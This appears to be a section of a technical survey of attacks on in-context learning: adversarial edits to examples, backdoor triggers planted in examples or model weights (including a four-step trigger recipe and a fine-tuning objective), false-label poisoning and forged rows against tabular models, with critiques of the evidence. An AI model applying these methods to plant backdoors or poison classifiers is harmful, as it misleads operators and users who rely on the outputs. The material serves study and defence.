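Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples make in-context learning less robust. The results on DBpedia and TREC fit that conclusion, but those on SST-2 don't. On SST-2, the success rate rose by 14 points while accuracy under attack hardly changed, because the model got more queries right before the attack and so had more correct answers to lose. As with GGI, a longer context also gave the attacker more text to edit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more altered ones.

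These figures also come from attacks that tailor the examples to each query, which someone who edits a shared set of examples usually can't do. When Wang and colleagues reused the edited examples on other queries, the effect shrank. On DBpedia with eight examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy averaged 78.6 per cent with clean examples and 52.7 per cent with examples edited for a different query. On RTE, the reused edits slightly improved accuracy.

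They therefore built a second version that attacks 15 queries together. It goes through them in random order for three rounds and keeps new edits only if they lower accuracy across all 15. On unseen DBpedia queries this lowered accuracy to 21.7 per cent, and on SST-2 from 93.7 to 55.3 per cent. The SST-2 figure is close to GGI's result. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7b with eight SST-2 examples, accuracy under GGI was 100 per cent on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, which is 50 per cent overall if both are equally common. GGI has the advantage of letting the attacker choose which label the model gives.

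Zhou and colleagues modelled their typo attack on advICL and call it the baseline most closely related to GGI. But the typo attack uses only keyboard slips, whereas advICL can also replace whole words, so the typo attack's poor results on LLaMA3.1-8b are weak evidence about how well advICL works.

### ICLPoison: distorting hidden states

Both GGI and advICL measure progress by the probability of a label for some query. ICLPoison, a method by He and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can't measure this on the victim model. The attacker can edit the pool of data from which an operator will later draw examples, but doesn't know the queries, the model, the template or the number of examples. The method uses an openly available model as a stand-in for the victim and looks for edits that disturb the stand-in's internal state.

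A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. He and colleagues take the vector at the last token of the prompt, since earlier work linked it to the model's idea of the task, much like θ in the Bayesian account. They first checked that it matters by adding random noise to these vectors in Llama2-7B. Noise in all the layers lowered accuracy more than noise in one. They therefore score an edit by the layer that it disturbs least:

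$$D(x, x') = \min_{l}\left\| \frac{h_l(x)}{\|h_l(x)\|} - \frac{h_l(x')}{\|h_l(x')\|} \right\|$$

Here x is the original example, x′ is the edited one, and h_l is the vector in layer l when the example precedes a dummy query. Dividing by each vector's length puts the layers on the same scale. Suppose one edit shifts three layers by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another shifts them by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. The second edit scores higher, 0.25 against 0.1, because the score is the smallest shift in any layer.

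The search makes up to five changes per example and leaves the label unchanged. It can replace words with synonyms, replace characters or append suffix tokens, and it chooses each change greedily by its score. It computes no gradients but uses the stand-in model's hidden states, so the attacker needs full access to some model, though not to the victim.

He and colleagues edited the whole pool and drew five examples for each prompt. Accuracy on SST-2, in per cent, was as follows:

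| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

The attack on the two GPT models used examples prepared on Llama2-7B. The loss of 9 to 20 points is much smaller than on Llama2-7B itself, but still larger than the loss from giving the examples random labels. Synonyms prepared with one template worked about equally well with two other templates.

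Llama2-7B's score of 18.5 per cent on SST-2 is well below the 50 per cent or so that it would get by guessing between the two labels. Either the model systematically reversed the labels or it often produced something other than a label, which the test counted as an error. If the attack mainly makes the model produce stray text, it would hurt the film classifier less than these figures suggest, because that classifier can only return one of its two labels.

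The assumption that an attacker can edit the entire pool is also a strong one. When He and colleagues edited a random 10 per cent of it, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and when they edited 20 per cent, it fell by 15. With five examples per prompt, editing 10 per cent of the pool puts at least one edited example in 41 per cent of prompts, and editing 20 per cent does so in 67 per cent. A single edited example was therefore probably enough to change some of the answers.

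Synonyms were harder to detect than suffixes. He and colleagues report the average loss per token, which they call "perplexity". On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, it rose from 4.66 for clean examples to 5.22 with synonyms and 9.58 with suffixes. Suffixes raised it much more clearly than in Zhou and colleagues' test, perhaps because that test scored prompts of four examples, where the odd tokens make up a smaller share of the text.

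### What gradients add

A gradient ranks the whole vocabulary in one pass, so using one should reduce the computing an attack needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that advICL needs more computing than a white-box method because it must estimate from outputs what gradients give directly. GGI's results on LLaMA3.1-8b suggest a larger benefit, at least with four or more examples, since the other methods tested had little effect on the model. But a fair comparison would give each method the same amount of computing. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that success rates rise smoothly as attackers use more computing, both for GCG and for BEAST, which searches without gradients.

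Howe and colleagues also used a much cruder attack as a baseline. It appends ten random tokens to the text and redraws them until the label changes or it runs out of attempts. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran this kind of attack alongside GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to label IMDB film reviews. Their set-up follows that of Howe and colleagues, who count successes only among texts the model labelled correctly before the attack. On the undefended classifier, random tokens succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and GCG in 97. After the classifier was trained on a regularly refreshed pool of attack texts, the rates fell to 8 per cent for random tokens and 58 for GCG.

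Almost any classifier of this kind may have some string of ten tokens that flips a given label. Gradients hardly help an attacker when such strings are common, because random guessing can find one, but they help a great deal once training has made the strings rare. In one exception, on Qwen-2.5-3B with the paper's own defence, random tokens succeeded 38 per cent of the time and the gradient-based attack GCG only 26 per cent. Testing a defence only against gradient-based attacks can therefore miss its weakness to simpler ones.

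The advantage of gradients also depends on how many random attempts the comparison allows. In jailbreak tests, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) used one random suffix per prompt as its baseline, with no search, and found that this baseline couldn't explain the success of suffixes optimised with predicted gradients.

All these tests of random tokens altered the query, and none used an in-context classifier. GGI's task is harder because one set of suffixes has to work on many unseen queries. Gradients may well help more there, but Zhou and colleagues' baselines don't include random suffixes, which would show how much of the effect comes from adding any odd tokens at all.

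Query-based search has an advantage in fluency. BEAST builds its suffix one token at a time from the suggestions of a small language model, which keeps the wording probable. In a small check by Howe and colleagues, BEAST got past a perplexity filter.

The measurements of GGI, advICL and ICLPoison are now mostly out of date, covering models from GPT2-XL, released in 2019, to LLaMA3.1-8b, released in 2024. The larger models were generally harder to attack, but that trend may not continue, since Howe and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers don't reliably become more robust as they grow. Ranking tokens by gradient still works on at least one newer model. Jiang and colleagues used it to insert tokens into questions for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model from 2025, and the inserted tokens spoiled the model's reasoning but left its answers correct. That attack changed the question rather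 than the examples, so it doesn't show whether altered examples would mislead a classifier built on such a model.

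## Hidden triggers planted in the examples or the weights

Unlike GGI's suffixes, a backdoor leaves ordinary queries almost unaffected. An attacker who writes the prompt can plant the trigger in the examples without changing the model, while one who supplies the model can plant it in the weights, but it must then work in prompts that other people write.

### A trigger in the examples

ICLAttack assumes that the attacker controls how the classifier is deployed, including its examples, and that users can only submit queries. Zhao and colleagues suggest a third-party spam filter as a realistic case. The trigger also has to appear in the query, so the attacker must either send the spam or work with someone who does.

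For film reviews, the attack has four steps:

1. Choose a target label, here "negative", and a trigger, here a short and innocuous sentence about having watched a film.
2. Assemble about 12 correctly labelled examples.
3. Add the trigger to the end of four to six negative examples and keep their labels.
4. Add the trigger to the end of any query that should come out negative.

In the template variant, the attacker rewords the phrase that joins some negative examples to their labels, then uses the reworded phrase after the query.

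Zhao and colleagues tried both versions on 15 open models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters (weights). Besides SST-2 and AG's News, they used OLID, a set of social media posts labelled as offensive or not. The target labels were "negative", "world" and "not offensive". ASR here is the share of test items from other classes that receive the target label once the trigger is in place. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

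| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, original context | Clean accuracy, trigger sentence | ASR, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy, template | ASR, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 91.3 | 99.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, OLID | 73.1 | 72.4 | 100 | 71.9 | 100 |
| OPT-6.7B, AG's News | 75.2 | 71.1 | 92.3 | 70.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-J-6B, SST-2 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
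| GPT-J-6B, AG's News | 76.2 | 76.0 | 94.4 | 71.8 | 98.0 |
| Falcon-180B, SST-2 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 | 80.8 |

Clean accuracy usually stayed within a few points of its original value. The largest loss was on GPT-NEO-2.7B, where the template variant lowered accuracy on AG's News from 69.5 to 61.7 per cent.

The template variant's clean accuracy of 91 per cent must have been measured on queries in the ordinary template, because with the malicious template OPT-6.7B labelled 99.9 per cent of positive SST-2 reviews negative.

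A control run confirms that the trigger sentence works through the examples. When the trigger was in the query but not in the context, the three smallest OPT models labelled between 1.0 and 2.6 per cent of positive reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues describe this control only for triggers in the text. The template variant needs one too, because the new wording itself may account for some of its ASR, which was above 80 per cent with a single reworded example.

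### How correct labels teach a false rule

Every label in the poisoned context is true, but the attacker puts the trigger only in negative reviews. The rule "reviews with this sentence are negative" therefore fits the examples as well as the real task does. Only a positive review with the trigger could show that the rule is false.

The more examples contain the trigger, the less likely it is that they all share a label by chance. In the four-review film context, two triggers placed at random would both land on negative reviews one time in six. In a context of 12 reviews, half of them negative, five triggers would all do so about one time in 132. Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. On SST-2, the ASR rose quickly with the number of triggered examples and stayed above 90 per cent once there were more than four.

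The trigger's position strongly affected the attack success rate (ASR). On OPT-6.7B, the ASR was 99.8 per cent with the trigger at the end of each text, 36.2 per cent at the start and 19.8 per cent at random positions. The trigger appeared with the negative label equally often in all three cases, so this co-occurrence can't fully explain the attack's success. At the end of a review, the trigger comes right before the label, so the model may simply be continuing a familiar sequence of words. The form of the trigger also mattered. Averaged over five OPT models, the ASR was 94 per cent for the sentence, 72 per cent for an unusual sentence structure and 52 per cent for a rare word.

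Other attacks make the association more explicit by changing the labels. In their survey of backdoors, Zhao and colleagues describe tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 16 examples. In one setting, the attacker put a trigger in eight randomly chosen examples, gave all eight the target label, and changed the instruction to encourage the wrong answer. The false labels are stronger evidence for the attacker's rule, but someone who reads the context can spot them.

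### Weaker results on later models

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran ICLAttack in *ICLShield*, and the results varied much more than in the original tests. On SST-2, the ASR was 99.8 per cent on OPT-6.7B, as before, and 93.3 per cent on LLaMA2-7B, but only 47.6 per cent on LLaMA3-8B, 6.9 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 7.2 per cent on GPT-4o. It was also low on some older models, such as GPT-NEO-2.7B, where it was 33.7 per cent on SST-2, compared with 97.9 per cent originally.

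Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on which examples the context contains, and this may explain the disagreement on GPT-NEO-2.7B. The low rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggest that a few correctly labelled examples have little effect on models trained to follow instructions. These rates are weak evidence about a determined attacker, since Ren and colleagues don't report adapting the triggers to those models. The results also don't cover any model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

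Attackers can also add an instruction to strengthen the examples. Zhao and colleagues combined triggered examples, altered outputs and a biased instruction to reach an ASR of 92.7 per cent on GPT-4 in a summarising task. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a similar attack that places a backdoor instruction and poisoned examples in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text.

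BadChain moves the trigger into worked examples that show their reasoning, and the attacker adds a false step that changes the final answer. Ren and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LLaMA3-8B included the false step in 98 per cent of responses and gave the attacker's answer in 69 per cent. For LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 86 and 8 per cent.

### A trigger in the weights

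A company that writes its own examples may still inherit a backdoor from a model it downloads. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a threat model in which the attacker supplies the model and the user chooses the template, the label words and the examples. The attacker wants triggered inputs from one chosen task to get the target label with any reasonable prompt, without reducing accuracy on that task's untriggered inputs or performance on other tasks.

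Kandpal and colleagues started from published models and chose a random token as the trigger. They built a training set from ordinary examples with their true labels and triggered examples with the target label, all in a single template. The trigger went at a random place in each text. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise

$$L(\hat\theta) = \text{average loss on the labels} + \lambda\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|$$

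θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the new ones. The last term penalizes the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages changes that might harm the model's other abilities. It also helped the backdoor work in templates that weren't part of the fine-tuning.

The tests used four examples per prompt, with templates and label words that the attacker hadn't trained on. The table shows the ASR (in per cent) on triggered inputs from non-target classes for GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The last column shows clean accuracy for GPT-J. Figures in brackets are for the original models.

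| Task | ASR, 1.3B | ASR, 2.7B | ASR, 6B | Clean accuracy, 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 48 (31) | 99 (4) | 100 (3) | 91 (92) |
| AG's News (4) | 62 (34) | 90 (40) | 59 (10) | 77 (82) |
| TREC (6) | 59 (1) | 37 (0) | 100 (2) | 86 (54) |
| DBpedia (14) | 2 (1) | 9 (1) | 81 (3) | 94 (75) |

Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of nearly 100 per cent for this method, but it reached that level in only three of the 12 cases. The largest model gave the most consistent results. In a further test with the SST-2 backdoor, its ASR was above 90 per cent on all 12 unseen prompts.

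Clean accuracy rose in nine of the 12 cases, because the fine-tuning also taught the model the real task. A user comparing models by accuracy might therefore prefer the one with the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that the prompts with the highest accuracy also tended to have the highest ASR, so a user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one will probably strengthen the attack.

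The damage to other tasks was easier to see. After the SST-2 backdoor was inserted, GPT-J's BLEU score for translating German into English, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 28.5 to 11.8. Someone who used the model only for film reviews would not have noticed this drop.

Further fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo-2.7B model for 500 steps on ordinary text. The ASR fell from 97 per cent to 37 per cent with Wikipedia articles, 13 per cent with web pages and 6 per cent with published books, the same as for the original model. Training the backdoor for longer didn't make it harder to remove. But the attack wasn't designed to survive further fine-tuning, and the kind of fine-tuning may matter. Zhao and colleagues report in their survey that backdoors in the weights can survive parameter-efficient fine-tuning,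 which updates only a small number of weights.

A user who can't change the weights can only defend against a backdoor through the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into the examples and kept the true labels, the attack success rate fell, especially on the smaller models. ICLAttack also combines triggers with true labels, but it puts them only on examples from the target class. In Kandpal and colleagues' defence, the trigger appeared with other labels too, which showed the model that it had nothing to do with the answer. This defence requires the user to know the trigger, and they found no prompt-based defence that worked without it.

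Replacing the examples removes ICLAttack, but a backdoor in the weights remains whatever the prompt contains. Such a backdoor also need not be limited to one classification task. For example, *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) trains models to follow any instruction the trigger surrounds.

### The dual-learning hypothesis

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for backdoors in the examples that builds on the Bayesian account of in-context learning. According to their dual-learning hypothesis, the model infers two concepts from a poisoned context: the real task, θ_T, and the attack, θ_A. Its prediction is a weighted average of what each concept predicts:

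$$P(y\mid C',x)=P(y\mid x,\theta_T)\,P(\theta_T\mid C',x)+P(y\mid x,\theta_A)\,P(\theta_A\mid C',x)$$

Suppose that for a triggered query, the task concept always gives the true label and the attack concept always gives the attacker's label. The probability of the attacker's label is then the model's belief in the attack concept. Ren and colleagues argue that this probability can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{P(\theta_T\mid C')}{P(\theta_A\mid C')}$$

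The ratio r is the probability the model assigns to the task concept divided by the probability it assigns to the attack concept, given the context alone. Before any examples, r equals the ratio of the concepts' prior probabilities. Each example then multiplies r by the probability of its label under the task concept, divided by the probability of its label under the attack concept.

In an invented case, the prior ratio is 4. Three poisoned examples each multiply r by 0.25, because their labels are four times as probable under the attack concept. Four clean examples each multiply it by 1.5. This gives

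$$r = 4 \times 0.25^3 \times 1.5^4 \approx 0.32$$

| Examples so far | r | 1/(r+1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.20 |
| Three poisoned | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Three poisoned, four clean | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Three poisoned, ten clean | 3.6 | 0.22 |

Adding six more clean examples thus lowers the supposed limit from 0.76 to 0.22 without removing any of the poison. ICLShield, the defence named in the title of Ren and colleagues' paper, is based on this idea.

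As evidence for the two concepts, Ren and colleagues wrote each one as an instruction and found that OPT-1.3B's answers under those instructions had similar distributions to its answers under the poisoned examples. This shows that the examples can have the same effect as the instructions, but not that the model represents two separate concepts. The test also covered only one small model and one attack.

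### Does the limit hold?

The limit fails if the task concept gives any probability to the attacker's label through ordinary error. In the last row of the table, the belief in the attack is 0.22. If the task concept gives the attacker's label a probability of 10 per cent, the label's total probability is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.10, or about 0.30. The excess over the limit could be larger on AG's News, where the models in the ICLAttack tests got roughly a quarter of ordinary queries wrong.

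The proof also assumes that the belief in the task and the belief in the attack are independent, which is impossible unless neither ever varies. The equation above allows only two concepts, so the two beliefs sum to one, and when one rises the other falls by the same amount.

That mistake is harmless, because the next step in the proof works without independence. That step uses Jensen's inequality, a rule about the averages of curved functions, to show that the average task-to-attack ratio over queries is at least r. The serious mistake is that Ren and colleagues then conclude that the attack's probability of success is at most 1/(r+1). This doesn't follow, since a few queries with very high ratios can raise the average while the attack succeeds on others.

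For example, suppose the belief in the attack is 0.9 for one triggered query and 0.1 for another. The average belief is 0.5, which corresponds to r = 1 and a supposed limit of 0.5. The individual ratios are 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 and 0.9/0.1 = 9, and their average is about 4.6, which must be above 1 by Jensen's inequality. Yet the attack succeeds on the first query with probability 0.9, well over the limit.

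Under the proof's assumptions, 1/(r+1) is exactly the average probability of success, so some queries must exceed it unless all have the same probability. This average is also not the same as the ASR. A two-label classifier returns the label with the higher probability, so the ASR is the share of queries whose probability of success exceeds 0.5. With an average of 0.22, that share could be as high as 44 per cent.

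Even the average depends on a step that Ren and colleagues take from *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which studied how to choose good examples. If queries are ordinary text drawn independently of the examples, the probability the model assigns to a concept, averaged over queries, equals the probability it assigns from the examples alone. This condition is reasonable for choosing examples, but a backdoor breaks it on purpose, because the attacker writes the trigger into the query to match the trigger in the examples. The trigger in the query could raise the probability the model assigns to the attack far above the level that r implies.

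The theory fits ICLAttack, the method that Ren and colleagues used for their classification tests, especially poorly. ICLAttack's poisoned examples have correct labels, so a task concept that always predicts the true label gives those labels a probability of 1, as the attack concept does. Each poisoned example then multiplies r by 1 instead of 0.25. In the invented case with four clean examples, r would be about 20 and the attack would succeed with a probability of only 0.05. More generally, if the prior favours the real task, correctly labelled poisoned examples could never make the attack more likely than not. ICLAttack's success rates of over 90 per cent on many models contradict this.

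The derivation probably goes wrong by discarding the probability of the example's text and keeping only that of its label. In a correctly labelled attack, the important evidence is that the trigger repeatedly appears in negative reviews, which involves both the text and the labels. A version that kept the text probability might account for ICLAttack, though it would be harder to calculate.

The formula also leaves out the order of the examples. But Falck and colleagues found a drift in models' forecasts that can't occur if predictions don't depend on order. Moving the clean examples might therefore change the result even when their number stays the same.

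The formula supports only a qualitative prediction that clean examples should weaken a backdoor in the context, and more so when their labels are improbable under the attacker's rule. It doesn't guarantee that any particular number of clean examples will be enough, so an operator who counts examples and computes 1/(r+1) could be falsely confident.

### Triggers compared with suffixes

Both ICLAttack and GGI alter the text of the examples and leave the labels correct. GGI needs gradients to find its suffixes, but it then works on queries that the attacker never touches. ICLAttack needs no search, but in its main form someone has to insert the trigger into each query. This is easy for a spammer who writes the messages and much harder for someone who wants other people's reviews misclassified. The template variant removes this difficulty if the attacker also controls the wording around the query.

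A trigger attack requires that extra access, but it is harder to notice. When GGI worked best, the classifier answered "positive" every time, which an operator could detect by testing it on a few labelled reviews. ICLAttack's trigger sentence left OPT-6.7B's accuracy on SST-2 at 91 per cent, so the same test would not reveal the attack.

An operator who suspects a backdoor needs test queries that contain the trigger, and how hard the trigger is to find depends on where it was planted. An in-context classifier's examples are short enough to read, and a sentence repeated only in the negative reviews might stand out. Kandpal and colleagues plant their backdoor in the model's weights, so the trigger doesn't appear in the prompt until a query contains it.

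## How false labels and rows in the context change predictions

GGI's suffixes and ICLAttack's triggers leave every label in the context true. A simpler attack, for someone who can edit the context, is to enter false data by relabelling an example or adding an invented one. The damage from a single false example depends on how the model combines its examples, and for one very simple model it can be calculated exactly.

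### One example that can force any output

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do linear regression in context. Each example pairs some features x with a number y, which follows from the features by a hidden linear rule. The model has to predict the number for a query. Their simplest model has one layer of "linear" attention, which omits the step that normally turns attention scores into weights summing to one. After training, its prediction is an average over the M examples:

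$$\text{prediction} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_{\text{query}}$$

W is a matrix that the model learned in training. Suppose there is only one feature, W is 1, and the context has eight examples in which every x and y is 1. For a query of 1, the prediction is the average of the eight products of x and y, which is 1. To change the prediction to −1, an attacker needs those products to add up to −8. If the attacker changes only one example, the other seven still contribute 7, so the changed one has to contribute −15. Setting either its x or its y to −15 gives (7 − 15)/8 = −1.

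Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can produce any desired output by replacing one example, whatever the other examples are, with probability one when the query comes from a normal distribution. The attacker can draw the replacement's features at random and solve for its label, or fix any nonzero label and solve for the features. Either calculation requires the model's weights, the query and the rest of the context. They attribute the weakness to the model's inability to identify and remove outliers, and note that ordinary least squares, the standard method of linear regression, has a similar problem.

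The theorem is less alarming for classifiers. A value of −15 stands out among ones, and with 80 examples the attacker would need −159. Class labels can't take arbitrary values. If the labels in the worked example could only be 1 or −1 and the features stayed at 1, one false label would lower the prediction from 1 to 0.75. Five of the eight labels would have to be false to make the prediction negative.

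Anwar and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used gradients to attack GPT-2-style transformers with eight layers and 40 examples per prompt. Changing the features of one example brought the output very close to the target, but attacks on labels alone generally had to change several examples. Examples calculated from the linear model's formula raised the transformers' errors but didn't produce the target output, which suggests that the transformers don't compute the same simple average as the linear model. Attacks on the larger models also transferred poorly, even between models that differed only in their random starting weights.

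Longer contexts could make the models more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but length made almost no difference when the proportion was fixed. The tests of GGI and advICL couldn't separate these two cases because every added example was also altered. The regression results suggest that robustness depends on the proportion of altered examples, though language models may behave differently.

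### How far language models follow false labels

The labels in a regression prompt are bare numbers, but those in the film classifier are the words "positive" and "negative". These words appear many times in the model's training text, and what the model learned about them there competes with the examples in influencing its predictions.

Early evidence suggested that the examples' labels hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples per prompt and replaced the labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. They concluded that the models use the examples mainly to learn which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how the prompt is laid out.

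Random labels are a mild attack because, in a task with two labels, about half of the assigned labels are true by chance. On the Bayesian account, the true and false labels roughly cancel out, so the model's prior in favour of normal labelling remains. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. A model trained specifically for in-context learning kept 92 per cent of the benefit that examples bring to classification, but GPT-J's performance dropped by nearly 10 per cent.

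Larger models followed false labels much further than smaller ones did. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. With all the labels flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7 per cent. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and GPT-3's fell only to the level of guessing, even at its largest size.

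Further training also affected how models responded to flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as little as 31 per cent, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after training on tasks phrased as instructions, never dropped below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that a different kind of further training, which makes models treat labels as arbitrary symbols, restored the ability to follow flipped labels. Training that makes a model better at learning unusual tasks from examples may therefore also make it easier to mislead.

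More recent small models are less resistant than those results suggest. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no examples, with eight correctly labelled examples, and with eight whose labels were systematically swapped. IMDB contains film reviews. In MNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

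| Dataset | No examples | Correct labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| AG's News | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| MNLI | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot flip their labels does not follow from their "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the exchanged one, which is impossible when the two differ, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. On SST-2, 52.6 per cent of the answers followed the exchanged labels, so eight examples with false labels had brought a good classifier close to chance.

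That is enough for the attacker in the label swap, who only wants the film classifier to make more mistakes. An attacker who wants to reverse the prediction for every review would need more examples or a more susceptible model. One false example lowered Llama's score by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The drop grows with each example, broadly as Bigelow and colleagues' account of accumulating evidence predicts.

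Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, but many deployed systems retrieve the examples most similar to the query. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when examples were chosen this way, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested. A false label seems to do more harm when its example resembles the query.

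### Exact copies of the target row

Alparslan considered a false row whose feature values exactly match those of the row being classified. Suppose a loan applicant can write to the table of past loans that supplies a classifier's context. They add a past loan with the same feature values as their application and label it "repaid". Tabular foundation models have no prior knowledge of what such a label means, so only the other rows provide evidence against it.

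The experiment used TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 on 30 public two-class datasets with only numerical features. Contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows. For each target row, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with copies of the target that had the wrong label. The same copies with the true label served as the control. The table gives the percentage of previously correct predictions that the false copies flipped, averaged over the datasets.

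| False copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 65 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 |
| 3 | 94 | 97 |
| 4 | 97 | 99 |
| 5 | 99 | 99 |

Across all the datasets, models and numbers of copies, copies with true labels flipped the prediction for only one target row. A single such copy also corrected 79 per cent of TabICL's earlier mistakes and 84 per cent of TabPFN's. The flips therefore came from the false label rather than from duplicating the row.

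The attack had almost no effect on other rows. Alparslan measured performance on those rows by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, so an operator who watched only overall performance would have missed the attack.

The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset and model. On a dataset of brain recordings, one false copy flipped both models' predictions for every target row. On a dataset of pulsar candidates, one copy flipped no predictions, but three flipped all of them. On puma8NH, a dataset about a robot arm, three copies flipped 100 per cent of TabPFN's predictions but only 12 per cent of TabICL's. Alparslan selected datasets on which both models reached an AUC of at least 0.8, so the rates may not apply to tables in general.

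An exact copy is the easiest version of this attack to detect, because an operator can search the context for duplicates of the query. Alparslan didn't test rows that only resemble the query. Those rows would escape such a search, but they might influence the prediction less.

### Two routes to a wrong prediction

TabPFN's weighted vote shows where the wrong answer comes from. The next table shows how TabPFN divided its vote, in per cent, for target rows whose predictions flipped. The first two lines cover rows that flipped after one copy, and the third covers rows that flipped after three.

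| Context | Rows with the true label | Genuine rows with the wrong label | False copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 11 | – |
| One copy | 23 | 45 | 31 |
| Three copies | 4 | 24 | 72 |

A single copy usually had more weight than any other row, but its 31 per cent was too little to win the vote on its own. If the genuine rows had shared the remaining 69 per cent in their old proportions, the wrong label would have reached only about 39 per cent. But the copy's label also shifted weight towards genuine rows of the wrong class, whose share rose from 11 to 45 per cent. Three copies could usually win the vote without this shift.

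TabICL has no vote to inspect, so Alparslan measured the vector that represents the target row just before the final step. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that a simple rule nearly reproduces TabICL's accuracy. The rule averages the vectors of each class's context rows and gives the query the class with the nearest average. A false copy could in principle affect this rule by moving a class average or the query's vector.

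In cases where the prediction flipped, adding one falsely labelled copy of the target to the context rotated the target's vector by about 39 degrees (an average cosine of 0.78 with its old position), and adding five copies rotated it by about 59 degrees. The class averages hardly moved, because the copy was only one of many rows in its class. After a successful attack with one copy, about 21 of the target's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label, compared with about one before the attack.

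The rule is approximate, since about a quarter of the rows that one copy flipped still lay closer to the average of their true class. Alparslan measured what changed inside the models but did not show which change caused the flip. The evidence for the vote is stronger. When Biloš and colleagues forced an older version, TabPFNv2, to spread its attention evenly over the context rows at one late layer, its accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

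### Sound inference from forged evidence

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. One false copy flipped 98.7 per cent of previously correct predictions for a random forest, 52 per cent for CatBoost (also based on decision trees) and 1.8 per cent for logistic regression.

The two extremes probably result from how these models learn. Each tree in a standard random forest trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63 per cent of the time. A fully grown tree trained on the copy will put the target row in the same group and give it the copy's label, so about 63 per cent of the trees, a majority, should vote for the wrong label. Logistic regression fits one weight per feature to the whole table, so a single row among hundreds or thousands barely changes the weights.

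Conventional models are therefore vulnerable to false rows too. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, though, because Alparslan chose the datasets by how well the tabular foundation models performed on them. CatBoost and TabICL had almost the same average but were vulnerable on different datasets. One copy flipped over half of CatBoost's predictions on the pulsar dataset and none of TabICL's, while TabICL was by far the more vulnerable on a dataset of speech sounds. Unlike a model that learns in context, a conventional model has to be retrained before a false row affects it.

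Alparslan interprets the tabular foundation models as making sound inferences from forged evidence. Their predictions followed the copy's label, shifted more when there were more copies, and took opposing evidence into account, none of which would be expected from faulty inference. As an example of opposing evidence, 17 target rows already had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the context, and a single false copy flipped none of their predictions.

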